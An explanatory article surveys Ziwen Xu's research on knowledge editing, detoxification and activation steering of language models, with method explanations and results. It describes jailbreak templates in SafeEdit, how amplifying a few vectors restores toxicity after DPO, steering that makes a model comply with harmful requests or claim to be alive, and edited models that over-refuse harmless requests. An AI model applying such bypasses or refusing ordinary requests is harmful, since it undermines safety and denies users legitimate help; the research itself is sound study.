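# Ziwen Xu on detoxifying and steering language models through knowledge and representation editing

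## Ziwen Xu's work and the editing of facts in trained models, 2023–2024

Ziwen Xu (徐子文) researches natural language processing at Zhejiang University in China, as a member of the ZJUNLP group. With Ningyu Zhang of the same group, Xu studies how to change a large language model's behavior after training. The first projects, in 2023 and 2024, altered a small part of the model itself. In 2025 the work turned to interventions that act only while the model runs, and in 2026 to measuring the drawbacks of such interventions. Its central claim is that developers can correct a model's facts or unsafe habits without the expense of retraining it and with little damage to its other abilities.

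Xu's part in the work grew over time. Xu was sixth of 14 authors on the toolkit EasyEdit, third of ten on DINM, a method for making models less toxic, and fourth of nine on WISE, a method for long runs of edits. The ACL Anthology's author page for *Ziwen Xu* lists Xu second of seven on Steering Target Atoms (2025), and first on the toolkit EasyEdit2 (2025) and on two 2026 papers about the limits of steering. Industry researchers took part early, as three of the nine WISE authors worked at Alibaba.

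Xu does not appear to have set out personal views in a talk or interview. The closest thing to a first-hand statement is *Take Control of What Your LLM Knows and Does* (2025), a joint article that Xu, Zhang and two colleagues posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One bibliographic database lists these papers under *Ziwen Xu* together with a study of face-video quality, which is apparently by someone else with the same name. That study is not among the 13 papers on the Hugging Face profile of *Xu Ziwen*.

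### Weights, layers and hidden states

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It does so through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-2-7B, the model that appears most often in this work. Each layer contains weights, the numbers that training has fixed. While the model runs, it represents every token by a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds something to that list. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, write the step at layer l as

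h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the hidden state and a is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. The last term, m, is the output of the feed-forward network, which transforms each token's state separately.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so the new behaviour persists for every later user until someone restores the old weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead alters the prompt or the hidden states, which the model computes afresh for every text. Most editing methods target the feed-forward networks, because earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge there.

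### Three tests of an edit

ZsRE, a standard set of questions for testing edits, includes the question "Which continent is Berkner Island in?", with the new answer "South America". Three tests are based on this question.

- *Reliability:* the edited model gives the new answer to that exact question.
- *Generalisation:* it gives the same answer to a rewording, "On which continent is Berkner Island located?"
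- *Locality:* its answer to an unrelated question, such as who gets football's golden boot in a tie, stays what it was before the edit.

Each score is the share of edits that pass, so 1.00 is perfect. In a long run of edits, researchers compute all three scores on the final model, so an early edit that a later one has overwritten counts as a failure.

Berkner Island in fact lies off Antarctica. The tests measure whether a model accepts an edit, not whether the edit is true. The EasyEdit team warned in its ethics statement that malicious edits could make a model toxic or biased.

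### EasyEdit

By 2023 several groups had published editing methods, but each had its own code, input format and test set-up, which made them hard to compare. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the methods behind a single interface. A user chooses a method and supplies a prompt and the desired answer, for instance a question about the US president and "Joe Biden". The software then edits the model, returns it and runs the tests. Besides the three above, these include portability, which is whether the model can reason one step further from the new fact.

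The toolkit covers three families of methods. Memory-based methods store new facts alongside the model. SERAC sends relevant questions to a small extra model, IKE places the edited fact in the prompt, and GRACE keeps a codebook of replacement hidden states. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second network to predict the weight change that will produce the desired answer. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT first find the layer that holds the fact, then calculate a change to that layer's matrix. Ten edits to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 6 seconds with MEND and 188 seconds with ROME, though MEND also needs training beforehand and used one and a half times as much memory.

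For the comparison with fine-tuning, which means continuing ordinary training on the new example, the team edited LLaMA-2-7B with ZsRE facts. Scores are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 56.9 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 57.0 |
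| ROME | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 60.6 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that editing beats traditional fine-tuning on reliability and generalisation. The first two columns of the table support this for most methods, but the fine-tuning baseline, FT-L, was weak. FT-L trains a single layer and limits how far any weight can change, and the team attributed its poor result to that limit. In March 2024 the EasyEdit project added another version, FT-M, which trains one layer on the target answer alone, and reported that it outperforms FT-L. In later independent tests, FT-M reached 100% reliability on the same dataset with the same style of marking. The table therefore supports only the narrower claim that editing beats one restricted form of fine-tuning.

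A model that can repeat a new fact, even in other words, often cannot reason from it. Portability measures that reasoning, and it deserves more attention than it got in the paper's headline. ROME leads FT-L by 35 points on reliability but by only six on portability.

### WISE and long runs of edits

A deployed model would need continual corrections, each made on top of earlier ones. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that existing methods could not pass all three tests together when edits accumulate in this way, and called this an "impossible triangle".

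In their results for LLaMA-2-7B, ROME and GRACE fail in different ways. ROME writes directly into the original weights. It scored 0.85 on reliability and 0.99 on locality after one edit, but 0.23 and 0.04 after 100, because the edits had damaged one another and the model's older knowledge. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and looks up a stored hidden state when a question matches an earlier edit. This protects everything else, but a reworded question seldom matches, and its generalisation score after 100 edits was 0.15.

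WISE is designed to combine the strengths of both approaches. At one layer, the feed-forward network turns its input into a list of activations, a, and multiplies that list by a matrix, W. WISE copies this matrix and makes all edits to the copy, W′, which is called the "side memory". The original matrix, the "main memory", never changes. Editing layer 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalisation with perfect locality, whereas editing the very first or last layers could push locality below 0.10.

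A routing rule then determines which matrix handles a given question x. WISE computes

Δ(x) = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖

Δ is the size of the difference between the outputs that the two matrices would give. During editing, the training procedure adds a penalty that pushes Δ up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones, with a set margin between them. WISE records the smallest Δ among the edited questions as a threshold. When a later question's Δ exceeds this threshold, the model uses the side memory. Any other question goes through the main memory and gets exactly the answer the unedited model would have given.

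When the penalty was removed, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72, but reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84. WISE therefore protects unrelated answers but makes the edits somewhat less reliable, so part of the triangle's trade-off remains.

There remains the problem of edits colliding inside the side memory. WISE handles it by splitting and merging:

1. It divides the edits into groups and makes one copy of the side memory for each.
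2. It draws a random mask for each copy, which allows only a fraction of the weights to change. With two groups, a fraction of 20% worked best.
3. It trains each group of edits into its own copy, within its mask.
4. It subtracts the original matrix from each copy to isolate the changes, and discards the redundant ones.
5. Where copies disagree on whether a weight should go up or down, it picks one direction and averages only the changes that agree with it. It then adds the result to the original matrix to form a single side memory.

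Two random masks that each cover 20% of the weights share about 4% of them. The best settings consistently had some overlap, near 3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors for the merge. They estimate that a fifth of the feed-forward weights at the chosen layer can hold at least 500 edits. For longer runs, the WISE-Retrieve variant keeps several side memories and uses whichever has the largest Δ for the question.

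The main experiment applied 1,000 ZsRE edits in sequence to LLaMA-2-7B and to Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size. These are the LLaMA results:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-EWC (fine-tuning with protection against forgetting) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
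| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

On Mistral, the mean for WISE was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the next best method. A second experiment replaced 600 false passages with the corresponding sentences from Wikipedia and scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the correct text a higher probability. On LLaMA, perplexity was 3.12 with WISE and 9.34 with GRACE. In a third experiment, the team taught the older GPT-J-6B about recently emerged entities and then tested it on natural text about them. After 75 edits, the model passed 37% of these tests with WISE and 28% with GRACE, compared with 21% for the unedited model.

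WISE with one side memory adds only about 3% to the running time and 0.64% to the number of parameters. The mean for WISE fell to 0.71 at 3,000 edits, or 0.73 with several side memories. It would have been 0.82 if the routing had always picked the correct side memory, which means much of the drop came from choosing the wrong one.

### Edits in realistic use

The most damaging independent evidence concerns how edits are scored. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baidu used EasyEdit's own code to run six methods, including WISE, on three open models. They then scored the same edits in two ways.

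The usual test, which they attribute to the WISE paper among others, relies on "teacher forcing". The tester feeds the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, so one wrong token cannot affect later ones. The tester also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches. None of this is possible in real use, where nobody has the correct answer. In the realistic test, the model responds freely to a normal instruction and stops on its own, and a second language model judges whether the answer is right.

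On ZsRE with the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, the reliability of a single WISE edit dropped from 0.999 to 0.139, and that of a GRACE edit from 0.986 to 0.033. Older and simpler methods declined less: ROME went from 0.964 to 0.741, and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, from 1.000 to 0.562. The team also built a benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering datasets. On QAEdit questions that the LLaMA model had previously got wrong, the six methods averaged 38.5%. FT-M scored highest at 61%, and WISE scored 22%.

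Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse in WISE's and GRACE's scores mainly to the text generated after the answer. The edited model often gives the right answer and then continues with false statements, so the edit has changed the answer without giving the model usable knowledge. A better stopping rule might recover part of the loss. But users read the whole output, and by that standard WISE's near-perfect scores for single edits were mostly due to how the outputs were marked. The scores over 1,000 edits depend on the same marking, so there is little reason to trust them either.

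Repeated editing lowers success further, to an average of about 10% across the methods after only 1,000 edits under realistic marking. Cao and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China, offer an explanation for methods that write into the original weights. They split each edit into a vector α, which is the change the edit makes to the layer's output, and a vector β, which determines which inputs trigger it. An input k receives the change α in proportion to how closely k matches β. A question about one edited fact should trigger only that edit, but in practice it also weakly triggers many others, and their contributions add up.

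The team called the sum "superimposed noise" and measured it in GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B under two methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. As noise rose, editing success fell slowly at first, then sharply past a threshold. Models with many MEMIT edits could no longer write coherent text. The team's remedy, DeltaEdit, forces each new α to point away from the earlier ones once noise grows too large, and it improved on the strongest rival by 16.8%. WISE's random masks address the same interference more crudely. Unlike these methods, WISE also leaves its main memory unedited, so accumulated edits cannot affect questions routed there.

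The tests were also limited in scale. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) objected in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* that researchers had tested editing only on small or synthetic sets, and they assembled more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. WISE's longest run was 3,000 edits. Newer methods are designed for many more edits. In June 2025 the EasyEdit project announced UltraEdit, claiming 20,000 edits to a seven-billion-parameter model in five minutes and stable scaling to millions. These claims address the objection about scale but not the one about marking.

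### ZJUNLP's response

The group acted on the criticism quickly. In March 2025 the EasyEdit project added the realistic evaluation from *The Mirage of Model Editing* to its toolkit, noting that it better matches real-world requirements. In May it announced a broader reassessment, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, as its own new blog post. Xu did not sign the post. Yunzhi Yao, Chen and four colleagues did, listing affiliations at UCLA, Northwestern and the National University of Singapore, although Yao, who is listed first, is a regular co-author of Xu's and worked on both EasyEdit and WISE.

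They discuss what editing should become now that the leading models reason through problems in many steps. They describe the field as in its infancy and find the usual benchmarks too easy, since these mostly test the edited fact with a direct question or a light paraphrase. AlphaEdit scores 91% on such paraphrases after a run of edits to Llama-3-8B, but they report that the text edited models write in practice remains unsatisfactory. In their example, a company has a new chief executive. The edited model names the right person when asked directly, but often gives the old name when the fact comes up inside a story or as one step of a longer question. This is the portability gap from EasyEdit's first table, and it matters more for a reasoning model, which has to use facts in intermediate steps.

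Xu's own article followed in July 2025. In it, Xu and colleagues also concede that "knowledge editing alone is not enough", but for a different reason. They still present editing as a way to replace a single fact in seconds with little disturbance to the rest of the model, and refer readers to the reassessment for further discussion. But they consider a permanent change to the weights poorly suited to controlling a model during use, whether by blocking harmful content, changing tone or persona between conversations, or redirecting a line of reasoning for a while. For these tasks they propose steering, with a strength the user can turn up or down.

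## SafeEdit and DINM: detoxifying a model by editing its weights, 2024

Before the group turned to steering for safety, it argued for permanently changing a model's weights. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) released SafeEdit, a collection of harmful prompts for testing such changes, and introduced an editing method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). The paper's first author, Mengru Wang, is not the Wang who led EasyEdit and WISE.

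### The case for editing over training

Developers usually make a model safer by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce examples of safe answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it is given two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more probable and the other less so. Users still find "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model trained this way produce harmful text.

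The DINM team suggests that SFT and DPO may only suppress the weights that produce toxic text. Those weights would stay in the model, and a new attack might activate them even if ordinary prompts no longer do. An edit could change them directly.

The evidence about DPO came from an earlier paper by another group. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the small model GPT2-medium before and after DPO. They wrote the output of a feed-forward network, given a hidden state x, as a sum:

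output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The vectors kᵢ come from the network's first matrix and the vectors vᵢ from its second, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. When x points in the direction of kᵢ, mᵢ is large and the network adds a lot of vᵢ to the hidden state. To find the toxic vᵢ, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then looked for the vᵢ closest to the probe's direction.

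On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed, and every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. But mᵢ fell, because tiny changes across many earlier layers together shifted x away from the kᵢ that set off toxic output. When Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of these kᵢ by ten, the score rose back to 0.458.

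They ended by asking whether a method could eliminate such regions, perhaps by updating only the weights responsible. DINM attempts something close to this by changing the vᵢ at the layer it edits while leaving mᵢ unchanged there.

### The SafeEdit benchmark

Fact-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT use the subject of a sentence, often a name, to find which weights to change. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Detoxification* that harmful requests typically have no such subject. SafeEdit therefore supplies whole behaviours to edit.

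SafeEdit covers nine unsafe categories with 540 harmful questions and 48 attack templates, which wrap a question in text meant to get past a model's safety training. Each entry contains a question placed in a template, one unsafe answer and one safe answer. GPT-4 generated the questions and the safe answers, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated the unsafe ones. The data are split into training, validation and test sets. Wang and colleagues also released a separate test file for a shared task at the NLPCC 2024 conference, where entrants could use either editing or conventional training.

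A classifier trained on English text marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the defence rate is the share of safe ones. The first test repeats the prompt used for the edit. Four more measure generalisation:

- *Question only:* the same harmful question without the attack.
- *New attack:* the same question inside a different template.
- *New question:* a different question inside the same template.
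- *Both new:* a different question inside a different template.

The last is the closest to real use, because a developer cannot know in advance what an attacker will ask or how. SafeEdit also tests question answering, summarising and fluency to measure how much the edit has harmed the model's other abilities.

### How DINM edits a model

DINM starts from a single harmful prompt with its safe and unsafe answers. It runs the model on the prompt followed by each answer in turn, and compares the hidden states at every layer ℓ. It then selects the layer where they lie furthest apart:

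ℓ* = argmax ‖h_safe(ℓ) − h_unsafe(ℓ)‖

The team calls ℓ* the toxic layer. Here is an invented example, with four layers and hidden states of only two numbers.

| Layer | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (2.0, 1.5) | (0.8, −0.1) | 2.0 |
| 4 | (2.1, 1.3) | (1.2, 0.1) | 1.5 |

DINM would choose layer 3. It then freezes the whole model except for the second feed-forward matrix in that layer, and trains this matrix for a few steps. The first part of the training objective rewards the safe answer Y to the harmful prompt X, with a fixed safety instruction S appended:

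L_edit = −log P(Y | X, S)

On its own, this could teach the model to refuse everything. The second part, L_keep, therefore uses an ordinary question and its ordinary answer. It is the KL divergence between the edited and the original model's predictions, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. DINM minimises the weighted sum

L = c · L_edit + L_keep

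where c sets how strongly the edit counts against the protection of ordinary answers. The safety instruction, or system prompt, remains part of the method after training.

DINM's selection rule finds the layer where safe and unsafe answers look most different, which may not be the layer that causes the unsafe answer. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a difference that arises early carries forward. In the example, layer 4 shows a gap of 1.5, but that gap carried over from layer 3. If layer 4 had widened the gap slightly, to 2.1, DINM would have edited layer 4 even though layer 3 had created nearly all of the difference.

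### First results

With an edit based on one example, DINM raised the average defence rate over the four generalisation tests from 43.51% to 86.74% in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% in Mistral-7B.

Lu and colleagues give a breakdown for the LLaMA model. Their averages for the unedited model and for DINM match the 2024 figures to two decimal places, so they are probably the original results rather than an independent replication. FT-L is the restricted fine-tuning from EasyEdit's tests, and WISE is the side-memory method for long runs of edits.

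| Test (LLaMA2-7B-Chat, %) | Unedited | FT-L | WISE | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 44.4 | 97.7 | 82.2 | 96.0 |
| Question only | 84.3 | 89.7 | 64.6 | 95.6 |
| New attack | 22.0 | 47.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| New question | 46.6 | 96.5 | 26.9 | 96.6 |
| Both new | 21.2 | 38.8 | 62.4 | 77.5 |
| Average of the last four | 43.5 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 86.7 |

(Lu and colleagues print 74.04 as the average for FT-L, but that number also includes the edited prompt.)

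Fine-tuning a single layer (FT-L) works as well as DINM when the attack template stays the same. DINM does better when the template changes, and it defends twice as often as FT-L when both the question and the template are new. On new questions, WISE defends less often than the unedited model, which suggests that a method designed to confine each edit to one fact is poorly suited to teaching a broad behavior such as refusing.

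The side effects of editing looked modest. The LLaMA model's question-answering score fell from 55.15 to 53.37 and its summarising score from 22.29 to 20.22. The DINM team also acknowledged that edited models repeated themselves more and sometimes refused harmless requests.

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time. Choosing which layer to edit mattered most on average across the tests. But on the hardest test, where both the question and the attack were new, removing the system prompt hurt both models more than removing layer selection did. Some of the protection against unfamiliar attacks therefore comes from the system prompt, which a developer can add to any model without editing its weights.

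### Harmless requests

SafeEdit's checks on ordinary ability turned out to miss the most serious side effect. Lu and colleagues added a test in which the original and the edited model answer the same harmless instructions, with the safety prompt in place for both. They scored how similar the two answers were in meaning, up to 100. They also changed the fluency measure so that it covered answers to safe requests. These are their results for DINM:

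| Model | Average defence, before and after (%) | Similarity on harmless instructions | Fluency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 33.0 → 99.4 | 3.9 | 7.89 → 1.20 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.5 → 86.7 | 13.6 | 7.66 → 3.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.6 → 74.0 | 66.2 | 7.41 → 6.69 |

Stronger defences changed the model's normal behaviour more. The edited LLaMA3 model's similarity score of 3.9, together with the collapse in fluency, means that it had almost lost its ability to follow ordinary instructions. The low similarity score alone would not prove this, since two helpful answers can differ. The model's question-answering score fell only from 64.83 to 62.98, so a developer who relied on that check would have noticed little.

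Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, ToxEdit, whose results help explain the failure. ToxEdit edits a copy of one feed-forward matrix and keeps the original. A classifier uses the hidden state at the end of each prompt to route harmful prompts through the edited copy and all others through the original, much as WISE routes questions about facts. On LLaMA3, ToxEdit defended against 98.6% of attacks on average and scored 95.4 for similarity. When the researchers removed the classifier and sent everything through the edited matrix, similarity dropped to 6.7. So the edited matrix alone is about as destructive as DINM's, and nearly all of the improvement comes from sending harmless prompts through the original.

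This remedy does not meet DINM's central aim, because the original matrix stays in the model with whatever toxicity it held. Any attack the classifier fails to recognise will reach that matrix, and recognition depends on the classifier's training data. Without jailbreak examples in that data, ToxEdit's defence against new attacks fell from 99.0% to 75.9%.

### Safe answers that are only noise

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, examined the text that edited models produced. They applied DINM to six open models, using ten training steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and tested 50 SafeEdit items. Unsafe answers largely disappeared, but in most of the models severe repetition replaced them, and Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing else. One sample output repeats the word "Car" over and over. A safety classifier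 passes such text because it contains nothing harmful. The team calls this "pseudo-detoxification".

That setting was harsh, and Dong and colleagues later chose learning rates five to ten times lower for four of the six models. On Mistral-7B, however, low learning rates left many unsafe answers in place, and extra training steps reduced them only up to a point while adding repetition. The original 96.84% for Mistral also depended on a safety classifier, so it does not measure how many of the safe answers were real refusals.

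Qwen2-7B was the exception. On 100 English prompts, DINM reduced its unsafe answers from 84 to 7 without noticeable repetition, and human annotators counted a drop from 88 to 3. FT-M, the stronger form of single-layer fine-tuning, left 31 unsafe answers. Editing Qwen2-7B in English also made it safer in Chinese, where only 3 of 100 prompts still drew an unsafe answer. For most of the other models, English edits transferred poorly to other languages, and edits made directly in Bengali or Hindi worked much less well than edits in English.

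A developer would also want to correct more than one behaviour. Dong and colleagues edited each model on ten unsafe examples, one after another. They tested all ten after every edit and counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B gave increasingly repetitive answers, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another until unsafe answers increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after eight edits. The team used a single random order, so another order might do better, but ten edits is far fewer than the 1,000 factual edits in WISE's main experiment.

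### The claim of erasure

The DINM paper's most distinctive claim is that SFT and DPO suppress toxic parameters, whereas DINM makes them less toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this claim, calls the distinction important, and describes DINM's changes as permanent. It also cautions that developers must check edited models carefully on harmless tasks.

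There is little direct evidence that DINM removes toxicity rather than suppressing it. Using a toxicity probe, as Lee and colleagues did, the DINM team found that the edited region in Mistral-7B was 2.72% less toxic than before. Unlike DPO, the edit changes nothing before the chosen matrix, so the same text sends the same activations into the matrix, and any effect must come from the matrix itself. But a region that keeps about 97% of its measured toxicity still has the capacity for harm. The weights might now produce refusals strongly enough to outweigh the toxic contribution, which would be another form of suppression. The team describes its account of the mechanism as hypothetical.

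A stricter test would be to try to restore the old behaviour, as Lee and colleagues did with DPO. If amplifying a few vectors made a model edited with DINM produce toxic output again, then DINM, like DPO, would have bypassed the toxicity rather than removed it.

Toxicity also may not sit in one place. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using four models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Lee is a co-author, so the paper partly revises Lee's earlier account. The researchers took the 256 feed-forward neurons (each a kᵢ with its vᵢ) most closely aligned with toxicity and set their activations to post-DPO levels. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model, and 16.5% in Mistral-7B. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, including many that push against toxicity.

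These results support half of the DINM team's argument, because DPO leaves the toxic vectors almost unchanged in these larger models too. But if toxicity is spread through the network, changing one matrix in one layer cannot remove it, no matter how well the change blocks toxic outputs in a test.

### Whether the edits last

An edit to the weights may not last, because developers routinely train models again to adapt them to new tasks. Two studies of factual edits suggest that this training erodes the edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned the models on other material, such as commonsense reasoning questions. Across 254 configurations, edits generally decayed substantially. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to LLaMA-2-7B fell from 93%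 to 50% after LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

Fine-tuning only the edited layers effectively removed the edits, with a modest loss on the new task. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that a model's original knowledge survives the same fine-tuning much better than edited facts do.

Neither study included DINM, and an edited tendency to refuse may last longer than an edited fact. But DINM's entire change is in one matrix, which a short round of training could alter. If safety edits decay as factual ones do, later fine-tuning would weaken the refusals before it weakened the underlying harmful knowledge.

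*Steer2Edit* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for weight edits, using a different method that converts steering into lasting changes to selected components of the weights. The tests used two kinds of jailbreak attack and measured ordinary ability in commonsense reasoning, coding and arithmetic. Edited versions of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused more attacks than versions steered with any of three methods at a similar level of ordinary ability, and the advantage grew as the attacks became stronger. With Mistral-7B, one steering method came close in some tests.

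## EasyEdit2 and Steering Target Atoms: changing behaviour while the model runs, 2025

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released *EasyEdit2*, a successor to EasyEdit that steers the model while it runs to avoid permanently changing its weights. They compare this to "administering medicine to the LLM".

A user can remove a steering intervention at any time and adjust its strength with one number, whereas an edit made with EasyEdit has a fixed size. Users can also combine interventions, such as one for safety and another for tone. Steering can also change behaviour that is hard to express as an edit to a fact, such as how long a model reasons or which language it uses.

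### The EasyEdit2 toolkit

The first main part of the software, the vector generator, runs the model on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers and computes a steering vector. Users can save this vector or take a ready-made one from a library that includes vectors for sentiment and safety. The second part, the vector applier, wraps the model so that the chosen vectors act every time it runs, and can also add a written prompt.

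Vectors for different purposes may change the same numbers in opposite directions, so a merging module offers several ways to combine them. The simplest is a weighted sum. Another, TIES, resolves conflicts in sign before averaging, much as WISE does when it merges its copies of a matrix. An evaluation module then scores the model's output with fixed rules, a classifier or a second language model.

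EasyEdit2 covers six kinds of behaviour, and the team gives one demonstration of each.

| Behaviour | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses a harmful request | Complies |
| Sentiment | Answers that an AI has no feelings | Answers that it is full of joy |
| Personality | Denies having human-like consciousness | Claims to be alive |
| Reasoning pattern | Compares 9.11 and 9.8 at length | Compares them in a few words |
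| Factuality | Names Joe Biden as US president | Names Donald Trump |
| Language feature | Answers in English | Answers in Chinese |

These cases are hand-picked, and one is not a clear success. The unsteered model gives the correct answer, that 9.8 is larger than 9.11. The steered output is much shorter, but as printed it ends with the statement that the integers are equal.

Xu and colleagues tell users that prompts often work well with little effort, and that increasing the steering strength does not reliably improve results. Performance can rise, fall and rise again as the strength goes up.

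### Contrastive Activation Addition

Much of the group's steering work builds on Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. It needs only two formulas:

v = h_pos − h_neg

ĥ = h + λv

Here h_pos is the hidden state at one layer when the model processes a wanted answer, and h_neg is the hidden state for an unwanted answer to the same question. In practice, researchers average the difference over many pairs to get the steering vector v. When the model handles a new prompt, the software multiplies v by the steering strength λ and adds it to the hidden state h at that layer. A strength of zero has no effect, and a negative strength pushes the model towards the unwanted answers.

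The weakness of CAA is that v contains every consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If the safe answers in the examples are also shorter and more formal, v will make the model's answers shorter and more formal as well as safer.

### Steering Target Atoms

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out these unwanted differences with a method called Steering Target Atoms (STA). Xu contributed equally with Mengru Wang, who led the work on DINM.

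STA relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a hidden state in terms of a much larger dictionary of features. The STA team calls these features atoms. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of atom activations, a, and a decoder rebuilds h from them:

a = JumpReLU(hW + c)

h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

The matrix W and the constants b and c are learned in training. JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few atoms are active for a given token. Each atom j has a direction dⱼ that it contributes to the hidden state when active. The network is trained to rebuild h accurately with as few active atoms as possible. Researchers hope each atom will represent one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in the hidden state usually mixes many.

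With an SAE in place, STA works as follows:

1. It runs the model on each question with its safe answer and again with its unsafe answer. It encodes the hidden states at one layer and averages each atom's activation over the tokens of the answer.
2. For each atom, it subtracts the average activation on unsafe answers from the average on safe ones. This gives Δaⱼ.
3. It subtracts the share of unsafe answers in which the atom is active from the share of safe ones. This gives Δfⱼ.
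4. It keeps Δaⱼ if Δaⱼ is at least α and Δfⱼ is at least β, and otherwise replaces it with zero.
5. It decodes the surviving values into a steering vector, v = Σ Δaⱼdⱼ + b.
6. It adds λv to the hidden state while the model runs, exactly as CAA does.

This example uses invented numbers. It has three atoms, a hidden state of two numbers, b = 0, and thresholds α = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

| Atom | Average activation, safe and unsafe | Δa | Share active, safe and unsafe | Δf | Direction | Kept? |
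|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 90%, 20% | 0.70 | (1.0, 0.5) | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 15%, 10% | 0.05 | (0.0, 2.0) | No |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1 | 80%, 40% | 0.40 | (−1.0, 1.0) | No |

Atom 2 is very active in a few safe answers, perhaps because they share a topic, so it fails the frequency test. Atom 3 is active more often in safe answers but hardly more strongly. Only atom 1 passes both tests, so the steering vector is 1.2 × (1.0, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.6). At strength 2, a hidden state of (0.5, 1.0) becomes (2.9, 2.2). If STA had kept all three atoms, the vector would have been (1.1, 2.5), which points mostly in the direction of atom 2, which is irrelevant.

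The frequency threshold affected the results much more than the activation threshold. When the team removed the activation threshold, the average defence rate of the pretrained Gemma-2-9B model barely changed, from 83.45% to 83.50%, but removing the frequency threshold lowered it to 81.16%. The selection was also less precise than the word "target" suggests, because the team set both thresholds at the top 35% position for the safety tests.

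### Safety results and their cost

The team tested STA on SafeEdit and on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scaled the CAA and STA vectors to the same length to make the comparison fair. The table gives the average defence rate over the two datasets and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Gemma-2-9B-it is the version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions.

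| Model | Defence: unsteered | CAA | STA | Maths: unsteered | CAA | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (pretrained) | 59.97 | 79.88 | 83.45 | 67.55 | 68.54 | 65.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 83.89 | 95.12 | 97.56 | 75.66 | 75.21 | 71.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.08 | 70.74 | 72.23 | 43.97 | 44.35 | 39.35 |

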